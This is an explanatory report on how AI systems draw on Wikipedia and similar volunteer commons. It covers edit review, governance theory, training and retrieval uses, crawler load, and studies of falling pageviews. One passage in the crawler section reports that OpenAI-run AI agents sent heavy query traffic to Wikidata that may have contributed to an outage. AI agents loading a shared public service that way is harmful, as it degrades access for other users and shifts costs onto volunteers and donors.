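# AI systems and the volunteer knowledge commons they depend on

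## What is a volunteer knowledge commons, and who checks what it says?

A knowledge commons is a body of information that many people build and maintain together and that anyone may use. The best known is Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia, which has let its readers edit its articles since 2001. By 2025 it had more than 65 million articles in over 340 languages (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026). Search engines and voice assistants draw on its text, and more recently large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done so too (Song, Yoo and colleagues, *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, 2026).

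Volunteers write Wikipedia and also check it. Checking means reviewing new text, looking for sources, correcting or deleting text, and settling disputes. Readers see little of this work, which is easiest to understand by following a single edit.

### The life of one edit

With a few exceptions, anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change appears without prior review by a person, though software checks it first. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) describes edit filters, patterns that the site compares with each edit before saving it. In the paper's example, someone types twenty random capitals and digits at the top of the sea otter article and presses save. The edit matches a filter for newcomers who add long runs of capitals, so the person sees a warning instead of the saved page and can revise and try again. Other filters only log or tag an edit. A few refuse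 it outright, though the guidelines reserve refusal for edits that almost every good-faith editor would reject and for cases the community has agreed on. The software could also block users automatically, but English Wikipedia seems never to have switched that function on, and many editors disliked the idea when it came up.

Now suppose the same person writes, in good English and without a source, that sea otters commonly live to the age of forty. No filter matches, and the sentence is public at once. Within seconds, bots (programs that edit the site) examine it. One of the busiest on English Wikipedia is ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning to spot vandalism and reverts it, restoring the previous version of the page. According to its Wikipedia documentation page, *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism when its operators hold false alarms to 0.1%, and about 55% when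 they allow 0.25%. The false sentence about otters is especially hard for it to catch because it hardly resembles vandalism.

Next, volunteers called patrollers watch the stream of recent changes, often with a tool such as Huggle, which lines up suspicious edits and lets the patroller revert one and warn its author in a few clicks. If patrollers miss a bad edit, editors who have put the sea otter article on a personal watchlist may catch it, or an ordinary reader may notice it. According to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the site's developers track their work, some wikis use a system named Flagged Revisions, in which experienced editors approve changes, while English Wikipedia has a simpler variant and a separate patrol for new articles.

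An editor who doubts the otter sentence can delete it or tag it "citation needed". If its author puts it back, the two can argue the matter on the article's talk page, which is a public discussion page. They will mainly appeal to Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which requires that readers be able to check that information comes from a reliable published source. Whoever adds or restores text is responsible for producing a source, even if they know the text is correct. Quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything that another editor has challenged or probably will challenge need a citation in the article itself. Wikipedia's own articles do not count as sources, and neither do websites that copy them.

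Once the author has offered a source in good faith, anyone who wants the sentence removed has to name a specific problem, for example that the source is unreliable or does not support the claim. Editors can remove even a well-sourced statement if they agree that it does not improve the article. When they cannot settle a dispute on a talk page, they can open a Request for Comment to ask the wider community for its views. These requests do not always end in a decision. Reeves and colleagues cite an analysis of 7,316 of them, which suggests that many achieve less than they could because editors lack the confidence to close them and act on the result.

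Bots and patrollers revert bad edits and warn the people who make them, and after several warnings to the same person, a bot can alert the administrators, as *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) describes. Administrators are volunteers to whom the community has given extra powers, such as deleting pages and blocking accounts.

### Who checks, and who pays

The Wikimedia Foundation, a US nonprofit, runs Wikipedia's servers and software and raises money from donors to pay for them. Its paid staff do not write the articles, and the people who check them are unpaid. An old copy of Wikipedia's recent changes patrol page describes patrolling as "entirely voluntary" and free of any obligation, so a patroller who gets bored or tired can stop.

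Few people do this checking. Vaseva and Müller-Birn counted 1,181 administrators on English Wikipedia in March 2019, about 6,100 users with special permission to revert edits quickly, at least 232 bot operators, and 154 people allowed to write edit filters, some of whom were no longer active. These figures understate the workforce, because plenty of checking needs no special permission. Still, Song and colleagues report that a fairly small core of very active editors does a disproportionate share of both the writing and the maintenance. As Wikipedia grew, a rising share of effort went into discussion, coordination and disputes. Reeves and colleagues put the share of edits made by bots at roughly 15%.

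A community's review capacity is the amount of new material its volunteers can check in a given time, which depends on the kind of material they receive. Undoing an obvious prank takes a click, less effort than the prank itself. Checking a plausible paragraph with four citations may well take longer than writing it, because someone has to find and read the four sources. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) lists uncaught subtle errors and volunteer burnout as results when edits arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Popular articles get steady scrutiny while obscure ones may get very little, so Wikipedia's overall reliability is a rough average over pages of quite different quality.

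In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a stretch. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments to measure how much the routine part of this work matters, comparing what happened to edits with and without the bot. While it was down, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long. A significantly smaller proportion of edits from those periods were reverted at first, but other editors and tools eventually got to the bad ones.

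The system still repaired damage during the outages, but more slowly, so anyone who read or copied a page before the repair got the damaged version. An article is accurate on a given day partly because a person or program repaired it recently. The study covers one bot on one edition, and outages of a few weeks at most, so it doesn't show how long volunteers would have kept up the extra work. It also covers only edits that someone eventually recognised as bad, and so can't measure how long undiscovered errors last.

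### Why some commons last

Wikipedia editors follow neither a manager, as employees do, nor prices, as traders do. The usual economic view recognizes only those two ways of producing things, so it is not obvious that a project like Wikipedia should work. In *Peer Production and Cooperation*, the law professor Yochai Benkler uses the term "peer production" for open, collaborative creation by scattered and varied groups that do not rely mainly on prices or hierarchy. It is commons-based when the result belongs to a commons. Benkler developed the theory in the early 2000s from the case of free software, which thousands of programmers were writing together, many in their spare time.

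In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, Benkler argues that the main advantage of volunteer production is better information about who can do what. A manager has only a vague idea of who could write well about sea otters, while someone who can do it already knows and can volunteer. Combining the contributions is harder, because volunteers who choose their own tasks also choose their own standards. Benkler suggests that a project can reintroduce a little hierarchy, use technology, or have volunteers do the integrating as well. Wikipedia does all three, through its administrators, its filters and bots, and its patrollers. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) goes further and argues that every successful system of this kind has some process for accepting or rejecting contributions. Wikipedia is unusual mainly because it runs most of that process after publication.

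Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people maintain shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many of these commons had lasted for generations, although theory predicted that their users would ruin them, because each user gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage. On this account, the commons that survive are governed, meaning their users have rules, and the ones that fail are open access, meaning anyone takes what they like. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts its survey of the theory from that distinction.

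Ostrom first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere, and gave up, because they differed too much from place to place. What the survivors shared was more general. Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, lists the conditions:

- clear boundaries around the resource and around its legitimate users;
- rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits;
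- a say in the rules for most of the people who live under them;
- monitoring by the users, or by people who answer to them;
- penalties that start very low and rise with repeated offences;
- quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts;
- a government that recognises the users' right to make rules;
- several layers of organisation where the commons is part of something larger.

A review of more than 100 studies found that two-thirds supported the list, with robust systems meeting most of the conditions and failed ones not. This is decent evidence, but it comes from comparing cases, and good rules may also be easier to keep in a commons that is already healthy. Laboratory experiments also support the list. Ostrom and colleagues gave eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less the more they overused it. Left alone, the players overused the pool badly.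 When they could pay to fine one another, they did it so often that the cost cancelled much of the gain. Players who could talk first, and who chose to set up their own system of fines, reached 90% of the best possible return.

Ostrom's cases also include commons that outsiders damaged by trying to help. In Nepal, farmers shared water from primitive dams of stone, mud and trees. The government and foreign donors replaced some of these with concrete dams. The old dams had needed constant repair, so farmers near the source depended on the labour of farmers downstream and had a reason to leave them water. The concrete dams removed that reason, and the upstream farmers took more than their share. Total harvests were often higher around the primitive dams, according to *Economic governance*, the Nobel Prize's public summary of the laureates' work.

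Much of the list describes Wikipedia well. Patrollers monitor edits, warnings come before blocks, talk pages give editors an easy place to argue, and the language editions set many of their own rules. Wikipedia's counterpart to the overuse of fines is strict quality control. Halfaker et al. identify this, and the automated tools that reject contributions, as key causes of Wikipedia's failure to keep newcomers, which is part of the long decline in its number of editors.

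The conditions fit imperfectly in other ways too. *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), which applies them to Wikipedia, finds the parallel with natural commons useful but imperfect, and notes that there are sometimes too few moderators. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) points out that monitoring and penalties in a digital commons depend on features of the platform, so whoever runs the platform has a central role that no villager has over a pasture. Boundaries differ most, because reading an article does not use it up the way grazing uses up grass, and Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the text. The resource that can run short is the volunteers' time, so the boundary worth guarding is the one around what gets added. The work has also never been shared in proportion to the benefits, since most readers have never edited anything.

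### Stack Overflow and Reddit

This report also draws on Stack Overflow and Reddit, which check content differently from Wikipedia. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Upvotes raise the author's reputation score, which gradually unlocks powers such as editing other people's posts or closing poor questions. Reddit consists of many separate forums called subreddits, where votes decide which posts rise to the top and volunteer moderators remove those that break the rules. Bots help the moderators but apply fixed rules rigidly, and *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) finds that humans are still needed for the grey areas, though the work takes time and causes psychological strain. Companies own both sites and earn money from them. Neither site has a general rule like Wikipedia's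 verifiability policy. A high score means that readers liked an answer or found that it worked, which is a fairly good test of code but a poor test of a historical claim. Findings about either site may therefore not hold for Wikipedia, and vice versa.

### Difference-in-differences

Geiger and Halfaker compared four outages, and it is unlikely that something else slowed the reverts every time. ChatGPT had only one release, on November 30, 2022, and many other things changed around then. Several studies of its effects therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

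A hypothetical encyclopedia has two sets of articles. A new chatbot answers questions about the first set well but can't answer any about the second.

| | Daily views before | Daily views after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles the chatbot can replace | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| Articles it cannot replace | 600 | 540 | −60 |

The second set also lost 60 views a day, though no chatbot could have caused that loss, so something else must have reduced readership, perhaps the time of year. The method subtracts this change from the change in the first set: −200 − (−60) = −140. The estimated effect of the chatbot is therefore a loss of 140 views a day, rather than the 200 that a plain before-and-after comparison would give.

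The answer depends on the scale. The second set fell by 10%, and if the first would also have fallen by 10%, it would have ended at 900. In that case, the chatbot reduced its views by 100, or about 11% of 900. Researchers who expect groups of different sizes to change by similar percentages use logarithms, which compare changes in relative terms. Reeves and colleagues do this when they compare editing on article pages with editing on talk and policy pages, where the amount of activity is very different.

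This method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. Researchers can support the assumption by checking whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but a later event could still have affected only one of them. The chatbot may also have affected the comparison group. If it drew away a few of that group's readers, it caused part of the 60, and the estimate of 140 is too low. The comparison between article pages and talk pages has this risk because ChatGPT could change how people use both. If the two fell by the same percentage, the method would show no difference between them.

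## How do AI systems depend on volunteers' work?

AI systems depend on volunteers' work in four ways. Developers train language models on it, and search tools fetch it when someone asks a question. Programs also read facts directly from Wikidata, the database volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Less visibly, developers use volunteers' judgements to decide which other texts to trust. Some of these uses require constant updates and others hardly any, so an old copy of Wikipedia would work well only for some of them.

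### Training text

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Training stores the results in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the model can then run without the collection. A developer therefore needs one copy of Wikipedia per model. Each successor needs a newer copy, because a model trained on an old one can still answer questions about the French Revolution but not about last month's election.

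Wikipedia is a small part of most AI training collections, but according to Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, it appears in nearly all the major ones, usually with extra weight. Extra weight generally means that the model trains on the same articles several times. The *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) lists Wikipedia copies in 22 languages, along with text from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Tele-FLM's developers gave such sources more weight because they considered them more credible than ordinary web text. The training mix in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) repeats Stack Exchange six times, which brings it to 13.5% of the total. That share is unusually high because the collection contains only public-domain and openly licensed text.

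To find out whether a model needs a text, someone has to train it again without that text, because heavy use alone doesn't prove need. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports such a test on The Pile, an open training collection. The researchers sorted the collection into nine categories and left out one at a time. Each time, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest, gave it some practice in answering questions, and tested it on 27 sets of questions. Common Crawl, in the table below, is a public archive of web pages.

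| Category left out | Share of the text | Change in average score | Change on Wikipedia-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −3.2 |

Leaving books or general web pages out of the training data hurt performance more than leaving out Wikipedia, even on questions based on Wikipedia. This is probably because large, mixed sources contain much of the same information, and many websites copy or paraphrase Wikipedia. Size also matters, since the average score fell by similar amounts per 1% of text removed, about 0.14 points for Wikipedia and 0.18 for Common Crawl.

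I would not lean hard on the 0.3.

Removing Wikipedia changed scores on individual groups of questions by between −5.3 and +7.2 points, so an average change of 0.3 is hard to tell from chance. The practice questions also came from a Google collection whose answers lie in Wikipedia articles, which gave every model some Wikipedia content back. The models were also tiny by current standards, at 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the result is consistent with *RegMix* (2024), which trained 64 small models on different mixtures of text. Skill at predicting general web text was a better guide to a model's performance on other tests than skill at predicting Wikipedia text, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

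*It's All Training* (2026) suggests that Wikipedia articles are more valuable as training text when language models rewrite them first. The study used language models to turn 58,698 articles into almost 80 billion tokens (word pieces) of questions, answers and reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text came within 0.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, on open-ended tasks and within 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests, with far less training text. It did worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. An otherwise identical model trained on about 17 passes through the plain text of English Wikipedia scored 16 or 17 points lower on multiple choice. However, the models that rewrote the articles had themselves trained on much larger collections, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could rely on Wikipedia alone.

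Averages can also hide a strong influence on narrow topics. Brazilek and colleagues traced the influence of 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare. They trained a small Llama model further on 236 passages, half from these edits and half from unrelated Wikipedia articles. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits in each of five runs. For other questions about the same companies and people, the edits were no more influential than chance would predict. This evidence is limited because the edits made up half of the extra training text, far more than their share of a real collection, and the comparison passages were not about animals. The study also measured how well the model predicted text, not the answers a chatbot gives. Gnauck, one of the researchers, belongs to the group that made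 the edits.

Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can measure how much those models depend on volunteers' work. The companies do not publish how much Wikipedia or Stack Overflow text they use, how often they repeat it in training, or the date of the copy they used. *It's All Training* adds that many leading laboratories now mix in artificial datasets, which are not public either, so volunteers' text may reach a model after another model has rewritten it.

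### Pages fetched to answer a question

In retrieval, a system fetches pages after someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search links, work this way. The system needs the page, or a recently stored copy, each time it answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the trending US searches it studied from March 13 to April 21, 2026, but for 32.1% on April 2, when the Artemis II mission launched. A copy of the web saved a month earlier could not have included news of the launch.

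Three other studies count citations. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real Google queries to AI Overviews and to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with web search on. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) covers several AI search engines, and its most-cited sites suggest that many of its questions were about climate and policy. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares Reddit's AI search with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which cited tax and health authorities far more often than they cited Reddit.

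| Study | System | Sample | English Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews | 61,212 links, March–April 2026 | 4.4% of links | 0.9% of links |
| Huang and colleagues | AI Overviews | 11,000 queries, published March 2026 | 28% of queries | 7% of queries |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with search | 11,000 queries, published March 2026 | 49% of queries | Almost none |
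| *Synthetic Sources?* | Several AI search engines | About 32,700 links, published May 2026 | 3.6% of links | 1.6% of links |
| *The Wisdom of the Loudest* | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | 4,932 links, published September 2026 | – | 0.4% of links |

The figures of 4% and 28% are closer than they look, because one counts links and the other counts queries. An Overview in the sample of Xu and colleagues had about eight links, so 4.4% of links is roughly one Wikipedia link for every three Overviews. The 49% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues took their queries from Natural Questions, which Google built around 2018 from searches for which a Wikipedia page ranked near the top. Both OpenAI models are also well behind the current ones.

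Wikipedia is one of the most cited sites, ranking first in *Synthetic Sources?* and second to YouTube in the study by Xu and colleagues, but most links go to other sites. Reddit's share depends heavily on the system and the questions. These samples contain too few programming questions to give a useful figure for Stack Overflow.

A link to a page does not show how much of an AI system's answer came from it. Huang and colleagues broke answers into single statements and estimated how strongly each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above the average cited page, and Reddit pages scored 22 points below it. These differences may partly come from the method, which looks for the best-matching passage on each page and so favours long pages, including many Wikipedia articles. Even when a Wikipedia page strongly supports a statement, the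 system may not have needed it, since another cited page may contain the same fact. Google does not publish how Overviews choose their sources, and outsiders cannot remove Wikipedia from those sources to see what would replace it.

### Facts from Wikidata

Wikidata stores facts as separate statements, such as a town's population or the name of its mayor, so a program can look one up without having to interpret a paragraph. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) recounts that Google has shown Wikipedia content directly in its search results since 2012, when it launched its own database of facts, the Knowledge Graph. Google's AI Overviews also draw on the Knowledge Graph, but outsiders cannot see how many of the statements in them came from Wikidata.

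Some facts in a copy of Wikidata go out of date faster than others. A date of birth stays the same, but the name of a mayor can be wrong the day after an election, and a company founded after the copy was made has no entry. The links between entries go out of date more slowly. *It's All Training* used these links to find articles on law, medicine and chemistry that its first selection had missed.

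### Signals of what to trust

Volunteers also make judgements that developers can apply to other people's text. For its first LLaMA model, in 2023, Meta trained a classifier to distinguish web pages that Wikipedia articles cite from pages picked at random, then discarded pages that did not resemble the cited ones. Wikipedia editors' choices of sources therefore influenced what else the model learned from. Most of the articles in *It's All Training* came from a list of "vital articles" on which volunteers rank topics by importance. YouTube began using Wikipedia content in 2018 to counter disinformation, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli.

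*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested the effect of filtering web text with a quality classifier, which rated Wikipedia higher than any other category. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the web text raised average question-answering results by 2.5 points, even though the model had less text to learn from. Removing the highest-scoring 27% instead lowered them by 3.1 points. These results concern quality filters in general, so only part of the benefit can come from volunteers' work.

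Volunteers' judgements about quality and importance need renewing less often than anything else they supply. A developer can train a classifier once and use it for years, and a list of important topics changes slowly. But a copy that is never updated would lack judgements about sources that appeared later or have since become unreliable. A classifier trained on examples of good pages from 2023 may also accept fluent AI-written text that nobody has checked.

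### What the crawlers cost

To collect all this, companies use crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk. The Wikimedia Foundation pays for the servers that answer them. It caches recently requested pages, which means keeping copies in regional data centres near its readers. A regional centre can send its copy of a page that someone nearby has just read, but a request for a page nobody has opened in a while has to go to a core data centre, which takes more of the Foundation's resources.

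People tend to read the same things at the same time. If 1,000 people in one region read the same article on the same afternoon, the first request goes to the core, and the regional copy can serve the other 999. Crawlers work through everything, so a crawler that downloads 1,000 obscure articles may send nearly all of its requests to the core.

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that reach the core data centres. Very roughly, an automated pageview was three or four times as likely as a human one to be resource-intensive. Human reading can be resource-intensive too. Wikimedia slides from 2025 describe how editors kept updating the article on Pope Leo XIV on the day of his election, and each update made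 the stored copies obsolete just as readers arrived.

Bandwidth for images, video and other media had also grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs that collect pictures for AI models. This left less room for surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Traffic doubled, some connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

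Mueller and colleagues work for the Foundation. Their bot figures include crawlers with purposes other than AI, so the 65% is not all due to AI. They also don't give the cost in money. In a comment under the article, an editor who signs as HaeB pointed out that the Foundation offers free bulk copies of Wikipedia's text but had offered none of its media files for over a decade. People who wanted the pictures therefore had few alternatives to crawling. Mueller replied that crawlers also take content available in bulk. Many operators would rather use one tool for the whole web than a special one for Wikimedia.

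More recent reports suggest the load is still growing. The Wikimedia Foundation's plan for 2026–27 describes "unprecedented increases in bot traffic". Some crawlers imitate human readers, and detecting them has become slower and more expensive, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025).

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, add another kind of traffic. In October 2026 the Foundation announced that agents run by OpenAI had crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's public query service. It believes the agents may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026). The Foundation has not shown that they caused the outage. The episode shows that AI systems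 consult Wikidata live, and their requests may slow it down for everyone else.

This burden falls on the Foundation's engineers and donors. It does not directly take up patrollers' time, because a crawler that only reads pages gives them nothing to check.

### Old text, fresh text and continued checking

AI systems depend on volunteers for existing text, new text and continued checking, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Developers clearly use the existing text, but experiments that removed Wikipedia from training data suggest that a small model loses little if it still has the rest of the web. Companies also already have copies of the existing text, which would stay the same if every volunteer stopped working.

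The need for recent text is easier to demonstrate. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* trained four versions of a model on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested each on tasks from different years. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 0.4 points lower on average for each year between the training text and the test. Further training on examples from the test's year did not eliminate the drop. Even *It's All Training* had to add documents on events and research too recent for its copy of Wikipedia. Retrieval can fill such gaps, but only if someone has written the new page. None of this proves that the page has to be on Wikipedia, since news sites report the same events.

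The evidence that AI systems depend on volunteers' continued checking is the least direct. The obvious test would compare a system that uses a well-checked Wikipedia with one that uses a Wikipedia whose volunteers have left, but this is hard to do while the volunteers are still there. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) comes somewhat close. It found that articles could work less well for retrieval after a language model had processed them, though rewriting an article is not the same as leaving it unchecked.

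The ClueBot NG outages, when bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, allow a rough estimate of the effect of one part of checking. The number of bad edits visible at any moment equals the number that arrive per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one lasts. If ten arrive every minute and last five minutes, a copy of the whole site contains about 50 of them, or about 100 if they last ten minutes. Quick repairs therefore protect AI systems as well as readers, even though no developer pays the people who make them. A subtle error that survives for a year matters far more than a prank that lasts five minutes, because every copy made that year will contain it.

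## Is AI drawing readers away from Wikipedia?

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that Wikipedia was getting roughly 8% fewer human pageviews, meaning page loads that its software attributes to people rather than automated programs, than in the same months of 2024. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* attributed the drop to AI, which probably did contribute. But the 8% figure is a before-and-after comparison that doesn't isolate AI's effect, and its size depends on how well the Foundation can tell readers from bots. A study of Google's AI Overviews provides better evidence, estimating that they reduced English Wikipedia's visits from search engines by about 5% in 2024.

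### Where the 8% came from

A few months earlier, the same statistics had shown growth. In May 2025, pageviews classed as human were 9% higher than a year before, and those from Brazil had jumped from 275 million to 1.5 billion. Foundation staff suspected bots, according to a public bug report, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025). Most of the Brazilian visits had not come through a link from another page, and the devices had no cookies, the small files a browser normally keeps from earlier visits.

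The bots got through because the filter accepted any visitor with fewer than ten pageviews as human before it checked anything else, including speed. A bot could load nine pages in a few seconds, change the details the filter used to recognise it, and load nine more. Engineers noticed that these bots seemed to follow every link on a page, including links to "diffs", which show what a single edit changed and which few ordinary readers open. The new filter looks for internet addresses that load several diffs within a day, and for groups of addresses in one country that load diffs of the same article within an hour.

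Once the new filter was running, the Foundation began recalculating its counts for the previous couple of months. It normally keeps the detailed logs needed for this for only 90 days, so it probably could not recalculate the 2024 counts. The 8% figure therefore seems to come from comparing a 2025 count made with the new filter to a 2024 count made with the old one.

That could exaggerate the fall. On an ordinary day in April 2025, before the surge, an early version of the new filter removed 3–4% of the traffic that the old one had counted as human, though this test may have covered only Brazil. Suppose the 2024 count was 100 and included 4 undetected bots, while the 2025 count was 92 and included none. The count would have fallen by 8%, but human reading would have fallen only from 96 to 92, or about 4%. The final filter may have removed less traffic than the early version, because engineers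 later reduced its false alarms.

The opposite error is also possible, since bots still counted as people would hide part of a real fall in human views. Pew Research Center reports that bots and other automated visitors produced more than 88 billion views in 2025. People have averaged about 508 million views a day over the past decade, or 185 billion a year. If the filter counted even 5% of the automated views as human, the human total would rise by more than 2%.

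Even a perfect count would not isolate AI's effect. People also look things up on social media, which the Foundation blamed alongside AI, according to Computing's report of the announcement. The summer Olympics and a US presidential election took place in 2024, and big events send people to Wikipedia. Google had also shown AI Overviews to US users since May 2024, so the feature may already have drawn some readers away in the earlier months of the comparison.

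### Newer figures

The 8% figure was still being repeated in 2026. Pew's January page on Wikipedia, for example, credits it to the Wikimedia Foundation's October 2025 announcement. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation calls the loss of pageviews and of visitors from Google "a structural shift" and says that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived through Google. The plan gives no new percentage for the decline.

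The public traffic counts for 2026 are hard to use. From November 1, 2025, traffic jumped on Wikipedias written in the Latin alphabet but not on most others, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*. An editor of the Afrikaans edition complained that the January 2026 figures were even worse. An increase in undetected bots seems the most likely cause, since people in many countries are unlikely to have started reading more on the same day because their languages share an alphabet.

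DataReportal's *Digital 2025* reports that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 22.7%, or 1.16 billion, from March 2022 to March 2025. The figures are estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb and do not depend on the Wikimedia Foundation's bot filter. Some of the decline may have come before ChatGPT's release, which was eight months after the period began.

In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) sampled 5,000 articles from Wikipedia's list of "vital articles". Across eight major languages, their monthly pageviews were 26% lower in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–2019. Villa thinks language models are probably the biggest cause, but also cites social media, apps and changes in Google's rankings.

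AI alone does not easily explain the differences between languages. English speakers took up chatbots in large numbers, and developers build and test their models mainly in English, yet English Wikipedia lost the least, about 15%. The Spanish and Portuguese editions have lost more than half of their views since January 2021. The jump of November 2025 falls within Villa's latest year, so undetected bots may be hiding part of the decline in all of these languages except Japanese and Arabic.

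Views of articles on mathematics, the physical sciences and technology fell by 43% to 85%, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. The order of the subjects was nearly the same in every language. This pattern would make sense if students now take their homework to a chatbot, though they could also have moved to video lessons.

Villa also found that on English Wikipedia, the most recently edited tenth of articles lost about 7% of their views, while the least recently edited tenth lost 34%. On Japanese Wikipedia the gap was only one percentage point. The English gap may exist because good maintenance keeps readers, or because editors spend their time on articles that people still read.

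### What AI Overviews did to search visits

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimate the effect of one AI product, Google's AI Overviews. Google gave Overviews to all US users in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until March 2025. For most of a year, many readers of English Wikipedia saw Overviews in their search results, while most readers of German and French Wikipedia did not.

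The October 2026 version of the paper uses difference-in-differences to compare English articles with German and French articles on the same subjects from December 2023 to December 2024. It measures search referrals, which are visits through a link on a search engine's results page. Wikimedia publishes monthly referral counts for each article but leaves out counts below 10. The researchers kept only articles with a published count in both languages in every month before the launch, which excluded the most obscure articles and left 499,927 English–German pairs and 530,873 English–French pairs.

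Their model multiplies three things together:

expected visits = usual level of the article in that language × factor for the month × e^β

The month's factor is the same for both languages. The last term applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards, so β measures how much English changed relative to the other language after the launch. A β of zero would mean no relative change, because e^0 is 1.

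Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English articles received 5.45% fewer search visits than they would have if they had kept pace with the German ones (β = −0.0561; e^−0.0561 ≈ 0.945). The fall was 4.82% relative to French articles (β = −0.0494).

The average of the two coefficients corresponds to a fall of 5.14%. After the launch, the English articles received about 1.85 billion search visits a month. Without that fall, they would have received about 1.95 billion, so the loss is about 100 million visits a month.

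The estimated loss of 100 million views a month is a little over 1% of the English Wikipedia's total. By Pew's count, Wikipedia gets 508 million views a day, and about half go to the English edition, or roughly 7.5 billion a month. The true loss may be larger, because the study behind the estimate counts only the page on which a visitor arrives. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from people following links from one article to another, so the study misses the further pages that lost visitors would have read. It also doesn't count people who asked a chatbot and never opened a search engine.

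Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the US and did not see Overviews at first, so the effect on those who could see them was greater than 5%. If about 40% of the traffic came from the US and only that part was affected, US search visits must have fallen by 5.14 ÷ 0.40, or nearly 13%. This is an upper estimate because Google extended Overviews to India, the UK and several other countries in August 2024, and to more than 100 countries in October, so more than 40% of the traffic was exposed for much of the period. If the average share was 60%, the fall among exposed readers was under 9%.

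### How firm is the 5%?

The estimate assumes that without Overviews, English search visits would have changed by the same percentage as German or French ones. To test how much the result depends on this assumption, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured how much the gap between English and each of the other languages changed from month to month before the launch. Their result holds if no monthly change after the launch exceeds 40% of the largest one before it for German, or 35% for French. They consider this quite robust because the test allows the changes to accumulate in one direction for eight months.

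I think the margin is fairly narrow. If the languages could drift as much after May as before, the method could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

The study also has only five months of data from before the launch, December to April, and no earlier summer. If English speakers use Wikipedia less in summer than German speakers do, that difference would be counted as an effect of AI Overviews. The researchers repeated the analysis as if Google had launched Overviews in March 2024 and found no significant change, but a test that ends in April cannot detect a summer pattern. OpenAI also released GPT-4o for free in the same week as Google's US launch, which matters only if English speakers took up GPT-4o faster than German and French speakers.

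The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Some of the bias may make the estimate too small. English had been gaining on French before May, and if that gain had continued, the loss relative to French would be about 11%. The same projection leaves the German figure at about 5%.

A comparison with Japanese Wikipedia gives a much larger estimate. Across 315,054 pairs of articles, search visits to the English versions fell by 16.53% relative to the Japanese ones. The comparison ends in July 2024, before Google launched AI Overviews in Japan. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat the result only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese audience is so different and the period so short.

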